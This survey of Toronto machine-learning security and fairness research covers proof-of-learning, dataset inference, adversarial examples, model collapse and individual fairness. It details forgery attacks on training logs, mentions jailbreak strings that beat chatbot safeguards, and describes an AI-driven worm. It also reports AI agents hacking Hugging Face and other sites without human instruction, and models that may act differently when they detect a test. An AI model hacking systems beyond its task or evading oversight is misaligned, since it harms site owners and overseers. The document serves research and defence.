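Even when a company leaves someone's data out of a new training run, outsiders can't easily confirm it. Researchers at Toronto came to this kind of problem through model theft. A trained model is a file of numbers that doesn't show who produced it. An employee can copy the file, or an outsider can use model extraction, sending a public model many questions and training a new model on its answers. Either thief can then fine-tune the copy so that its parameters no longer match the original's.

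The usual defence against model theft was watermarking, in which the owner trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) note in *Dataset Inference* that watermarking requires retraining and lowers accuracy. The watermark can also fail to carry over to a stolen copy, because the secret inputs look nothing like the ordinary data a thief uses to make the copy.

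### Proof-of-learning: keeping the training log

An owner knows every step that led to the final parameters, while a thief usually has only the end result. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this difference into evidence. Six of the seven authors were at Toronto, including Nicolas Papernot. Their protocol works like this:

1. The trainer starts from random parameters drawn from a standard distribution and records them.
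2. Every k steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint. For every step, the log also records which examples were in the batch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the step size.
3. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
4. In a dispute, the verifier first tests whether the starting parameters look like a random draw.
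5. The verifier finds the Q largest changes between checkpoints in each pass through the data. For each one, it reruns the k steps from the earlier checkpoint and accepts the result if it is within a distance δ of the next logged checkpoint.

If training started from an existing model, the log must also include a proof for that model. Otherwise, a thief could fine-tune stolen parameters for a few steps and claim to have started from them by luck.

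The tolerance δ allows for the small random errors that hardware and low-level software introduce, which grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-20, for 78,000 steps on CIFAR-10. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting parameters and batches, the second model ended up 96% as far from the first as an independently trained model would be. Rerunning one step at a time from the logged checkpoints produced an error of only 0.1% of that distance, so a verifier has to check short segments.

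Shorter segments need more storage. With a checkpoint every 10 steps and Q = 5, the verifier reruns 50 of the 390 steps in each pass, about 13% of the training. The trainer has to keep 7,800 checkpoints, which take up about 8 gigabytes for ResNet-20. For a model with seven billion parameters, the same number would take up about 109 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per pass was still accurate enough, but then each pass has only one segment, and checking it takes as much computation as training.

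#### Why forging looked expensive

A thief with the final parameters might try to run gradient descent backwards, looking for earlier parameters from which one training step leads to the current ones. Checking a candidate requires computing a gradient, so each backward step takes at least as much computation as a forward one. The backward path also has to end at parameters that look randomly initialized, and in the experiments it did not.

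A thief could also splice two real logs together by training a new model briefly from a random start, fine-tuning the stolen model briefly, and presenting the two logs as one. The combined log is real except for one huge jump in the middle. A verifier that checked one random step per pass would find the jump about once in 390 tries, but one that checks the largest changes finds it immediately.

These were arguments against particular attacks. Jia and colleagues offered the claim about running training backwards only as a conjecture. They also noticed that a thief who knew Q could make Q large but real updates in each pass to distract the verifier from the others.

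### Cheap forgeries

The first published attack came within months, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The attacker invents a series of checkpoints, then alters training examples until they appear to produce each change between checkpoints. Many of the original Toronto researchers tried to reproduce this and reported their results in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They agreed that the protocol was insecure, but thought the attack was poor evidence of that. One version never worked for either team, probably because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, while a ResNet-20 update has about 270,000. Another worked only if the attacker could choose the checkpoint interval, which the verifier is supposed to set.

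Fang and colleagues then built two better attacks. One, the infinitesimal update attack, exploits the fixed tolerance δ. Suppose a model has one parameter, its stolen value is 100, and δ is 1. The thief picks a random start, say 0, and logs the checkpoints 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 100, along with a step size close to zero. Because the step size is so small, a verifier that reruns the training from 40 gets 40 again. The log has 40.5, which is within the tolerance, so the verifier accepts it. The thief never trains anything, and the batches can be random. The attack succeeded even against a verifier that checked every segment.

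The other attack is the distraction that Jia and colleagues had foreseen. In each pass, the thief makes five real updates with a very large step size and fills in the rest by drawing a straight line between checkpoints. The attack passed verification every time, because a verifier that checks the five largest changes sees only real training.

A simple repair stopped both attacks in tests by Fang and colleagues. The verifier drops the fixed δ and requires the error to be smaller than both the logged change and the rerun change. In the one-parameter example, the rerun barely moves the parameter, so the verifier allows almost no error and rejects the log. But nobody has proved that this rule is safe against new attacks. A proof would need a better theory of how noise affects training.

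#### What the attacks leave standing

Both forgeries contain steps that no real training would produce. Fang and colleagues found no efficient way to build a log in which every step is real and the last one produces the stolen parameters. The parameters of two ResNet-20 models that differed only in their random choices were 71 units apart, although each set had a length of about 55. When the researchers tried to steer a new model towards a stolen one, no training image they tested produced an update in the right direction. They conclude that such attacks probably do not exist at present, though they cannot rule them out.

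Timestamps should also still settle many ownership disputes, with little need for the rerun. If the owner publishes a signed log before the theft, the date alone is enough to defeat anyone who later claims exactly the same parameters. The rerun matters more when there is no rival claim, for example when a regulator wants to know whether a developer trained a model as stated. In such cases, forgeries that take little compute are a serious problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a version of proof-of-learning that resists them among the field's unsolved problems.

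The protocol also has two limits that changing the tolerance would not remove. The verifier must see the training data, and the log cannot link a model to an imitation trained on its answers, because the imitation has a real training log of its own.

### Dataset inference: many weak signals

Dataset inference can detect imitations by looking for traces of the owner's training data in the suspect model. Pratyush Maini and colleagues developed it at Toronto while he was an intern there. Training tends to push a classifier's training examples away from its decision boundaries, where its answer changes from one class to another. It should therefore take slightly more distortion to make the model call a cat a dog if the picture was in the training set than if it was new. A copy inherits some of this pattern, even if the thief saw only the original model's answers.

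To measure the distance, the owner can add random noise to an image in a fixed direction, a little more at a time, until the label changes. Repeating this in 30 directions gives 30 distances per image. The owner then trains a small model to turn the distances into one score, using images from the original model's training set and images from outside it. A statistical test then compares the suspect model's scores on the owner's private images with its scores on public ones.

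One image reveals very little. Suppose that scores for training images differ from those for other images by 0.3 standard deviations on average. The best guess about a single image is then right only 56% of the time. But averaging cancels out the noise. With n images in each group, the gap between the two averages is

z = 0.3 × √(n/2)

standard errors. For n = 50 this is 1.5, and an innocent model would show a gap that large about 7% of the time. For n = 200 it is 3, and the chance falls to 0.13%. For n = 1,000 it is 6.7, and the chance is about one in 100 billion. This chance is the p-value.

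Maini and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that membership inference on a single record gets closer to guessing as the training set grows, while dataset inference does not get worse. In their experiments on image classifiers, the owner needed to reveal fewer than 50 private images in most cases to reach 99% confidence, meaning a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Even ten images were often enough:

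| Suspect model | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| New design trained on the stolen data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Trained only on the original model's labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 |

A thief could try to hide the signal by training with differential privacy. Maini and colleagues expected this to require a much smaller ε than protecting individual records does. This makes sense, because ε limits the privacy loss for one record, and the limit for 50 records together is 50 times looser.

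### Did a language model train on this book?

Language models have no simple decision boundary between a few classes, and most are trained on each text only once or a few times. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Toronto and other institutions, showed that existing membership inference attacks on these models were much weaker than they seemed. A leading attack, Min-K% Prob, had reached an AUC of about 0.7 at telling Wikipedia articles that a model had trained on from articles written later. On a random split of articles from the same period, it was no better than guessing. It again reached 0.7 when the researchers replaced the training articles with old articles that the model had not trained on, which showed that the attack was detecting the age of the text.

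Their own method is for an author who suspects that a company trained a model on her book:

1. She gives a neutral arbiter passages from the published book, along with comparable passages that nobody else has seen, such as unused drafts.
2. The arbiter splits both sets in half. On the first half, it computes 52 membership scores for each passage, most of which depend on how well the model predicts the text.
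3. A linear regression learns which scores separate published from unpublished passages. This step is necessary because the useful scores vary from one kind of text to another.
4. The arbiter applies the regression to the other half and tests whether the average scores differ.

The researchers tested this on the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public. With 1,000 passages from each of the Pile's 20 subsets, the test identified the training text every time at a threshold of p < 0.1. Many p-values were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower, and about 100 passages were enough for more than half of the subsets. When both sets came from text the models had not trained on, the test produced no false positives.

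The 0.1 threshold is stricter than it sounds because the researchers combined the results of ten random splits with a very strict formula. Ten p-values of 0.05, for example, combine to 0.40. Ordinarily, a threshold of 0.1 should produce about two false positives in 20 tests, which sounds too lenient for a court. The false-positive tests also used less data, so a small hidden difference between the two sets would have been harder to detect.

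### False positives and missing held-out data

A test used to accuse someone of stealing a model needs a low false-positive rate, and critics doubt that dataset inference has one. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), which examined the original version for classifiers, argues that the theory for linear models does not carry over to realistic networks, and that the test can wrongly flag a model as stolen if its owner independently collected the same kind of data. Even in the linear case, the accuser has to reveal many private examples to keep false positives rare.

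In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object more generally to using membership inference as proof. Measuring a test's false positive rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the disputed data, and nobody can retrain a huge model to find out. Dataset inference uses unpublished passages as a substitute for that experiment, so its result is only as reliable as the match between the published and unpublished passages. An author's drafts are a doubtful match because she had reasons for publishing one version and rejecting the other.

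Zhang and colleagues recommend methods in which the accuser controls the randomness. For example, an author could pick one of 1,000 random strings by lottery and hide it on her website. If a model had not been trained on that string, there would be a 0.1% chance of it being the most predictable of the 1,000 to the model. They also accept watermarking data and extracting long passages from the model. The lottery helps only authors who set it up before the company collects their work.

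#### Responses in 2025 and 2026

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) confirms that held-out text matching the training data is hard to find. Even when blog posts by a single author were held out at random, they differed detectably from the posts used for training. The paper proposes having a language model write new text in the author's style. Synthetic text has its own quirks, so the method has to check whether membership scores help separate the two sets better than the wording alone does.

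The method seems to need a lot of text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested it on sets the size of a typical AI benchmark, and it was right in only 12 of 32 cases. It missed nearly all the data that the models had trained on, because the difference between real and synthetic text masked the evidence of training. With much larger sets to imitate, the synthetic text became almost indistinguishable from the real text, and the problem largely disappeared. A prolific newspaper might therefore be able to use the method, but a poet probably has too little text.

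Other methods do not need the model's internal probabilities, which companies often hide. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's outputs and reports failures only when the company trained on less than half of the disputed samples. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed text and measures how much its outputs change on the rest. The change is larger if the model had already trained on that text, apparently because fine-tuning restores what the model had partly forgotten. Both methods make dataset inference easier to run, but they do not by themselves answer the objection about false positives.

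### Proofs that keep the data secret

A company can use cryptography to prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the data. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can always prove a true statement and has almost no chance of passing off a false one. The company first publishes a commitment, which binds it to a specific dataset without revealing the data, and then proves that it carried out a certain calculation on that dataset.

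Papernot co-authored two such systems with researchers elsewhere. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) covers decision trees, which classify people through a series of simple questions. The company trains its tree with an algorithm designed to limit differences between groups, then proves that it followed the algorithm. On standard datasets about crime, credit and income, certification took less than two minutes.

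*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) does the same for differential privacy. The company proves that it ran DP-SGD on the committed data, and the auditor receives a certificate for a specific ε. A company that could choose its own "random" numbers for the noise could choose ones that hide very little, so the protocol generates a random seed that the company cannot bias.

Testing a finished model by attacking it can show that its privacy loss is at least a certain amount, but cannot set an upper limit. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that such tests cannot verify any guarantee of differential privacy, because a training program could behave perfectly until it receives a secret trigger and then output the training data.

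The main obstacle is computation. Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours for a CIFAR-10 model with 91% accuracy, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving one answer from a finished model is far easier than proving how it was trained, because training is a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. Kaizen, a system from outside Toronto, combines proofs of many training steps more efficiently. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

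For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model with secret parameters has a stated loss on a public set of texts. The proof does not show that every training step was correct, but a verifier can check it without rerunning the model.

Even a perfect proof covers only the data the company commits to. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) notes that Confidential-PROFITT relies on the company to use its real training data. A dishonest company could commit to an invented dataset that makes its tree look fair and still produce a valid certificate. One possible remedy is for the auditor to collect the data for the fairness check, which would test how the tree treats people the company did not choose.

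## Adversarial examples, model collapse and the 2026 AI worm

Nicolas Papernot first became known for attacks that change a model's input but not the model or its training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, a classifier recognised a panda in a photograph, but labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after a change too faint for people to notice. Papernot did most of his work on such attacks as a doctoral student at Penn State, before he came to Toronto in 2019.

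### Small changes that add up

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the parameters. Goodfellow's attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient for the input, x:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Every pixel value changes by the same small amount, ε (unrelated to the ε used in privacy research), in whichever direction raises the loss. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every number by 0.03 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.017, which is why ordinary noise rarely fools a model.

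In 2016 Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker can make adversarial examples without the parameters needed to compute the target model's gradient. They sent inputs to a model they could not inspect, trained a substitute on its outputs, and made adversarial examples for the substitute. Many of these transferred, meaning they also fooled the original model. Against one commercial image service, 84% of them worked.

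That year Papernot and Goodfellow also released CleverHans, a free software library of standard attacks, so that researchers could test their defences against the same attacks. The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Papernot's Toronto lab now uses the name too.

Defences have done worse than attacks. Defensive distillation, one of Papernot's defences, cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% on one network, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it within about a year. The most dependable defence is still adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked images. By 2024 the best such model classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a standard attack, compared with about 94% of unaltered ones. But in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues, including Papernot, found that models trained to ignore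 small changes may also ignore changes that actually turn one digit into another.

Language models have the same weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd text that made open-weight chatbots answer harmful requests and also worked on commercial chatbots. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations. Developers should probably assume that a determined attacker can fool their model, and limit what the model can do once that happens.

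### Model collapse

A model can also go wrong without an attacker if it learns from the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Papernot, a co-author, was at Toronto, but most of the other authors were at British universities.

A bell curve shows the mechanism. Start with a curve whose variance, a measure of its spread, is 1. Draw 100 samples, fit a new curve to them, discard them, and draw the next 100 from the new curve. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. That mean is always at least as central to the samples as the true mean is, so the fitted variance comes out 1% too low on average. After t generations,

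expected variance = (1 − 1/100)ᵗ

and for t = 100 this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The median variance after 100 generations is only about 0.13, lower than the average because a few runs in which the curve stays wide pull the average up. Correcting the 1% bias keeps the expected variance at 1, but the median still falls to about 0.36, because a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves the variance below where it started. Larger samples slow the process greatly. With 10,000 samples per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is still 0.99.

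In model collapse, rare events disappear first. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among 100 samples, and a model that estimates probabilities only by counting those samples will then never produce it. Shumailov and colleagues found a similar decline when they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its predecessor. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

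#### Keeping the original data

An obvious objection to predictions of model collapse is that developers can keep the original data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared training on data that are replaced in each generation with training on data that accumulate. For linear regression, they proved that the error keeps growing if new data replace the old but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. Their experiments with language and image models gave consistent results.

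The same thing happens with the bell curve if each generation adds 100 samples to the existing data and fits the curve to all of them. At generation k, the new samples are only 1/k of the data, and the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100k²). The total loss of variance is about 1.6%, however many generations follow. In the *Nature* paper, keeping 10% of the original text also greatly reduced the damage.

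This reply convincingly answers the prediction that AI models will inevitably decay, because developers keep their old data and can filter synthetic text or check it, for example by running generated code. But it doesn't show that synthetic text is harmless. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved in 2024, for a simplified model, that even one synthetic example in 1,000 can stop larger datasets from improving the results. New human writing also becomes harder to collect as machines write more of the web.

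### An AI worm in a closed laboratory

Papernot's most publicised work from Toronto concerns how attackers can misuse a model that works properly. A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry, which spread worldwide in 2017, relied on one known flaw in Windows, so installing the patch for that flaw blocked it. In June 2026 Papernot's group demonstrated a worm that used a freely downloadable language model to choose a different attack for each machine. It also used the computing power of machines it took over, so a hacker could attack at almost no cost, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*.

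The researchers ran the worm 15 times on an isolated, simulated company network of 33 machines. Goldman (2026) reported in *A new AI-powered computer worm* that, in a week without human help, the worm broke into an average of nearly three-quarters of the machines and established a lasting presence on nearly two-thirds. It could also exploit flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

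The choice of model matters as much as these figures, because a company can refuse dangerous requests or close a user's account when it runs the model itself, but not when the model runs on someone else's computer. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, said in Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* that people can easily strip the safeguards from such models, and that the study therefore undercuts the belief that only the most advanced models are dangerous.

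#### Publishing a dangerous result

The group released its findings on 2 June. Papernot said the team had first removed anything that could help attackers, and it did not name the model it used, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. He argued that researchers had to understand the threat before criminals did, and that others were already trying to build such worms in private.

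Outsiders can't easily check that last claim, though Mike Wilkes, security chief at Aikido Security, said in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that it was safe to assume. Withholding the details was clearly right, but it probably makes the result harder for other researchers to reproduce.

#### How worried should defenders be?

Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit that studies AI security, told Goldman that the result was bigger than Mythos, an Anthropic model that had alarmed companies by finding many software flaws. He was struck that an ordinary downloadable model was now good enough. David Lie, who did not take part in the study, called it a "wake-up call" but pointed out that AI can also help repair the weaknesses it finds.

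Critics objected mainly to the test network. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that it contained many deliberately vulnerable machines with no active defences. He said that even basic monitoring could have flagged some of the worm's activity. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, told Goldman that moving large model files around a network would also create unusual traffic, although this advantage for defenders will shrink as models get smaller. Hutchins called the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", since ordinary malware can also target any device with vulnerable software.

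The critics are right that the infection rates are weak evidence of how the worm would spread in a well-defended company, but many companies have poor defences. Ari Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI security specialist who now runs a security start-up, said that most organisations already have more known flaws than they can fix. The next experiment should run the same worm on a network with normal patching and monitoring to measure how much those defences slow it down.

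### Testing models before release

In September 2026, Papernot told Adina Bresge that the lesson he took from the worm was that AI mostly exposes how weak existing security is. He said many systems are protected just well enough that attacking them isn't worth the trouble, and AI reduces the effort required. He would spend money on basics such as stronger authentication before hoping for a sophisticated AI defence.

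Under his proposal, universities would test new models before companies release them, and would try to break the models' safeguards. He argues that companies would gain credibility they cannot give themselves, and that governments could rely on the results without anyone suspecting interference. The worm study supports part of his argument by showing that a university lab can study a dangerous ability in isolation and decide what to publish.

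Getting access to models is the harder part. The worm's model was free to download, but a company has to hand over an unreleased one, and its government may object. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing until October 2026, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Publishing also doesn't protect people once anyone can download a model, so tests of open-weight models would have to come before release to do much good.

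### The October 2026 open letter

Testing can be dangerous. In the first of the incidents that prompted the October letter, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed similar incidents. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists these cases and an AI agent's failed attempt to hack the Library and Archives Canada website.

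*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* appeared on 13 October. Papernot and Hinton signed it, and Reuters counted signatories from 34 countries. Lie said he and others drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Its first recommendation is strong containment for models capable of hacking, starting with an air gap, which means no connection to the internet. The second is an international body to standardise good practice for methods that allow models more outside access than an air gap does. The third would require organisations to report containment failures to this body, which should eventually make them public.

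Many agents work by searching the web, installing software and using online services, so testing them behind an air gap may miss both their abilities and their mistakes. Developers can build an imitation internet, but a model may behave differently if it detects the imitation. The letter's second recommendation, which is to find safe ways of reconnecting models, is a partial concession to this problem. The air gap is therefore best seen as a temporary measure, and a reasonable one for models that have already broken out of weaker containment. How long it lasts depends on how quickly governments agree on the new body, and such agreements tend to be slow.

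Others doubt that a new body is needed. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign the letter and has blamed the incidents mainly on engineering failures. That view is compatible with most of the letter, because its first recommendation is better engineering. Six large companies had signed a White House safety accord a month before, but it was voluntary and had no formal means of enforcement.

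Ten days after the letter, OpenAI said it would no longer let its most advanced models access the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company was responding to the incidents, and the letter may not have influenced the decision. The change applies only to training, while the letter's request also covers testing and deployment.

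Containment by developers would not have stopped the Toronto worm, because anyone could already download its model for free. The useful measures against that threat are those Papernot recommends to ordinary organisations, and perhaps testing models before developers publish their parameters. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has published guidance by Toronto and Vector Institute researchers for organisations that run AI agents themselves. The guidance covers preventing harm beyond an agent's intended task, and each organisation can adapt it to its own level of risk.

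## Fairness between similar individuals

A model can be secure and private and still treat people unfairly. For example, a lender's model may learn from past decisions that favoured one group. Deleting race or sex from the data does little to prevent this, because other details, such as an address or browsing history, often reveal them. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is a common remedy that requires the model to approve the same share of each group. Individual fairness instead requires a model to treat two people similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter for the decision.

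*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defined this idea mathematically. Two of its five authors, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, were at Toronto, though both did part of the work while visiting Microsoft Research. The other three were at Microsoft and IBM. The paper's main example was a tracking network that sorted web users into 66 groups. A credit card company used these groups to decide which cards to show each visitor. Such a system could steer minorities towards worse offers without anyone intending it.

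### The condition

A decision rule M gives each person x a probability for every possible outcome. The rule is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between two applicants, from 0 if they are identical for the purpose of the decision to 1 if they are completely different. D is the distance between their outcome probabilities. For a loan decision, which has only two outcomes, the simplest version of D is the difference between their probabilities of approval.

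Suppose two applicants, Ana and Ben, are 0.1 apart. If the lender approves Ana with probability 0.7, it must approve Ben with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. If the lender instead uses a strict cut-off that falls between them, it approves Ana with probability 1 and Ben with probability 0, which breaks the condition. A fair rule therefore needs some randomness near any cut-off, which rejected applicants may consider unfair.

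A rule that treats everyone identically always meets the condition but is useless to the lender. Dwork and colleagues showed that a linear program, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints, can find the most useful fair rule. The unknowns are each person's outcome probabilities, and every pair of people adds a constraint, so 10,000 applicants give about 50 million pairs to constrain.

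If the lender expects to earn 1,000 dollars from Ana and lose 600 on Ben, the program maximises

1,000 p(Ana) − 600 p(Ben)

while keeping the two probabilities within 0.1 of each other. The best fair rule always approves Ana and approves Ben with probability 0.9, for an expected profit of 460 dollars. If the expected loss on Ben is 1,400 dollars instead, the best fair rule never approves Ben and approves Ana only 10% of the time. The condition limits how differently the lender treats them, but it does not guarantee that either gets a loan.

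### Why equal rates are not enough

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples in which a rule satisfies statistical parity but is plainly unfair:

- **Choosing the wrong people.** In one group the most talented students go into engineering, and in the other they go into finance. An employer that ignores this and picks finance students from both groups gets equal rates but misses the best candidates from the first group.
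- **Setting people up to fail.** A firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority, then uses their poor results to justify discrimination later.
- **Targeting a subset.** An advertiser shows an advert to equal shares of both groups, but picks people from one group who are likely to want the product and people from the other who are not.

Individual fairness can imply statistical parity if the two groups are similar enough. The earthmover distance between two groups is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their positions to match those of the other. Dwork and colleagues proved that, when no two people are more than 1 apart, this distance equals the largest gap in approval rates that an individually fair rule can produce. Suppose the distance between people is the difference in their credit scores, which run from 0 to 1. Everyone in one group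 scores 0.6, while half the other group scores 0.6 and half scores 0.8. Moving half a group by 0.2 gives an average of 0.1, so the approval rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

When the groups are further apart, an individually fair rule can approve very different shares of each. For these cases, the paper proposes a form of affirmative action. It matches members of the disadvantaged group with members of the other group, keeping the average distance between matches small, and treats each person like their matches. This makes the approval rates nearly equal and preserves individual fairness within each group, but may violate it between the groups.

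### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy is a special case of the same condition, with datasets in place of people. The distance d(x, y) between datasets x and y is ε times the number of records in which they differ. The condition must also compare probabilities by their ratio, as Preempt's guarantee for ages and salaries does, so that no outcome is more than e^(d(x, y)) times as likely for x as for y.

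This is differential privacy with δ = 0 when the inputs are two datasets that differ in one record. For Ana and Ben, it means neither can be more than about 1.105 times as likely as the other to get a loan, or to be refused one.

The link allowed Dwork and colleagues to borrow the exponential mechanism from privacy research. It replaces each person with a randomly chosen stand-in, with nearby stand-ins more likely to be chosen. They proved that the stand-ins stay close on average if people differ in only a few independent ways. They also proved that the unavoidable loss can grow with the number of ways people differ, so fairness may require a large loss when the relevant differences are complex.

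### Learning fair representations

The linear program covers only the people in it, so it gives no rule for new applicants. It also needs someone to supply the distances. In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues tried to solve both problems. All of them except Dwork were at Toronto.

Their method describes each person as a mixture of prototypes, typical points learned from the data. The weight on a prototype falls exponentially with its distance from the person, so someone at distance 1 from one prototype and 2 from another gets weights of 73% and 27%. Training balances three goals: both groups should use each prototype equally often, the mixture should preserve as much other information about the person as possible, and predictions from it should be accurate. The method also learns how much each attribute counts towards the distance, separately for each group.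 For example, good grades in economics might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sport might predict it in another.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 German bank customers, 45,222 adults from a US income dataset and 147,473 patients. It made the gap between groups very small while staying fairly accurate, and its predictions for people with similar recorded attributes were more consistent than those of three other methods. But the consistency test could not show whether people with similar recorded attributes were the right people to compare.

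A fair representation should also stay fair when someone else uses it for a new purpose. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues, all at Toronto, replaced the prototypes with a neural network that encodes each person's data. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the person's group from the encoding, and the first learns to prevent this.

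The adversary's score is its accuracy on one group plus its accuracy on the other, minus 1. Suppose a lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women. An adversary that guesses "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone else is right about 70% of men and 50% of women, so it scores 0.2, which equals the gap in approval rates. If the best possible adversary scores only 0.05, no lender using the encoding can produce a gap above 0.05. But the adversary used in training may not be the best possible one, so a low score from it doesn't guarantee a small gap.

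The researchers tested the encoding on health data by predicting ten kinds of insurance claim not used in training. Its predictions were fairer than those of all four other methods on seven of the ten. The researchers measured fairness by equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The method's guarantees cover only groups, so it had moved away from individual fairness.

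### Learning to defer

In many settings a model only advises a person, such as a judge or a doctor, who may also be biased. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) studied models that can either predict or pass the case to a person. Earlier methods gave every pass the same penalty, so the model passed when its prediction was uncertain. Their method, learning to defer, bases the penalty on how likely the person is to get that case wrong. If the model has a 30% chance of misdiagnosing a skin cancer and the doctor has a 40% chance, the model should make the diagnosis despite the uncertainty. Training can also penalise differences between groups in the error rates of the combined decisions of the model and the person.

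The tests used the health data and COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, with other neural networks in place of human decision-makers. Some of these simulated decision-makers were accurate but ignored fairness, some were strongly biased, and some were unreliable for one part of the population. With the first two types, learning to defer gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than deferring based on uncertainty alone. With the third, the best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone.

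This is good evidence that the algorithm can adapt to another decision-maker's strengths, but weak evidence about real judges. In the COMPAS test, the simulated judge knew whether each defendant later committed a violent crime, which no real judge could know when setting bail.

### Who decides which people are similar?

The main objection to individual fairness is that there is no agreed way to measure similarity. Zemel and colleagues noted that the original framework partly replaces the problem of fairness with that of finding a fair way to measure the distance between people. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who look very different but may have a similar risk of stroke. The right comparison depends on the decision being made, and the people who choose the comparison can introduce their own biases.

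*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that the condition compares only similar people. If two applicants are 0.9 apart, the lender may approve one with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. The condition also applies to each decision in isolation, so it leaves out the history-dependent fairness that Sheila McIlraith's group studies.

Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying the distance measure was among the hardest parts of their framework. They replied that lenders and colleges already use such measures, including credit scores, and should make them public. A regulator could set the measure or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and people could then challenge and improve it. This is a good argument for openness, but publishing a measure doesn't make it fair, since a credit score may reflect past discrimination.

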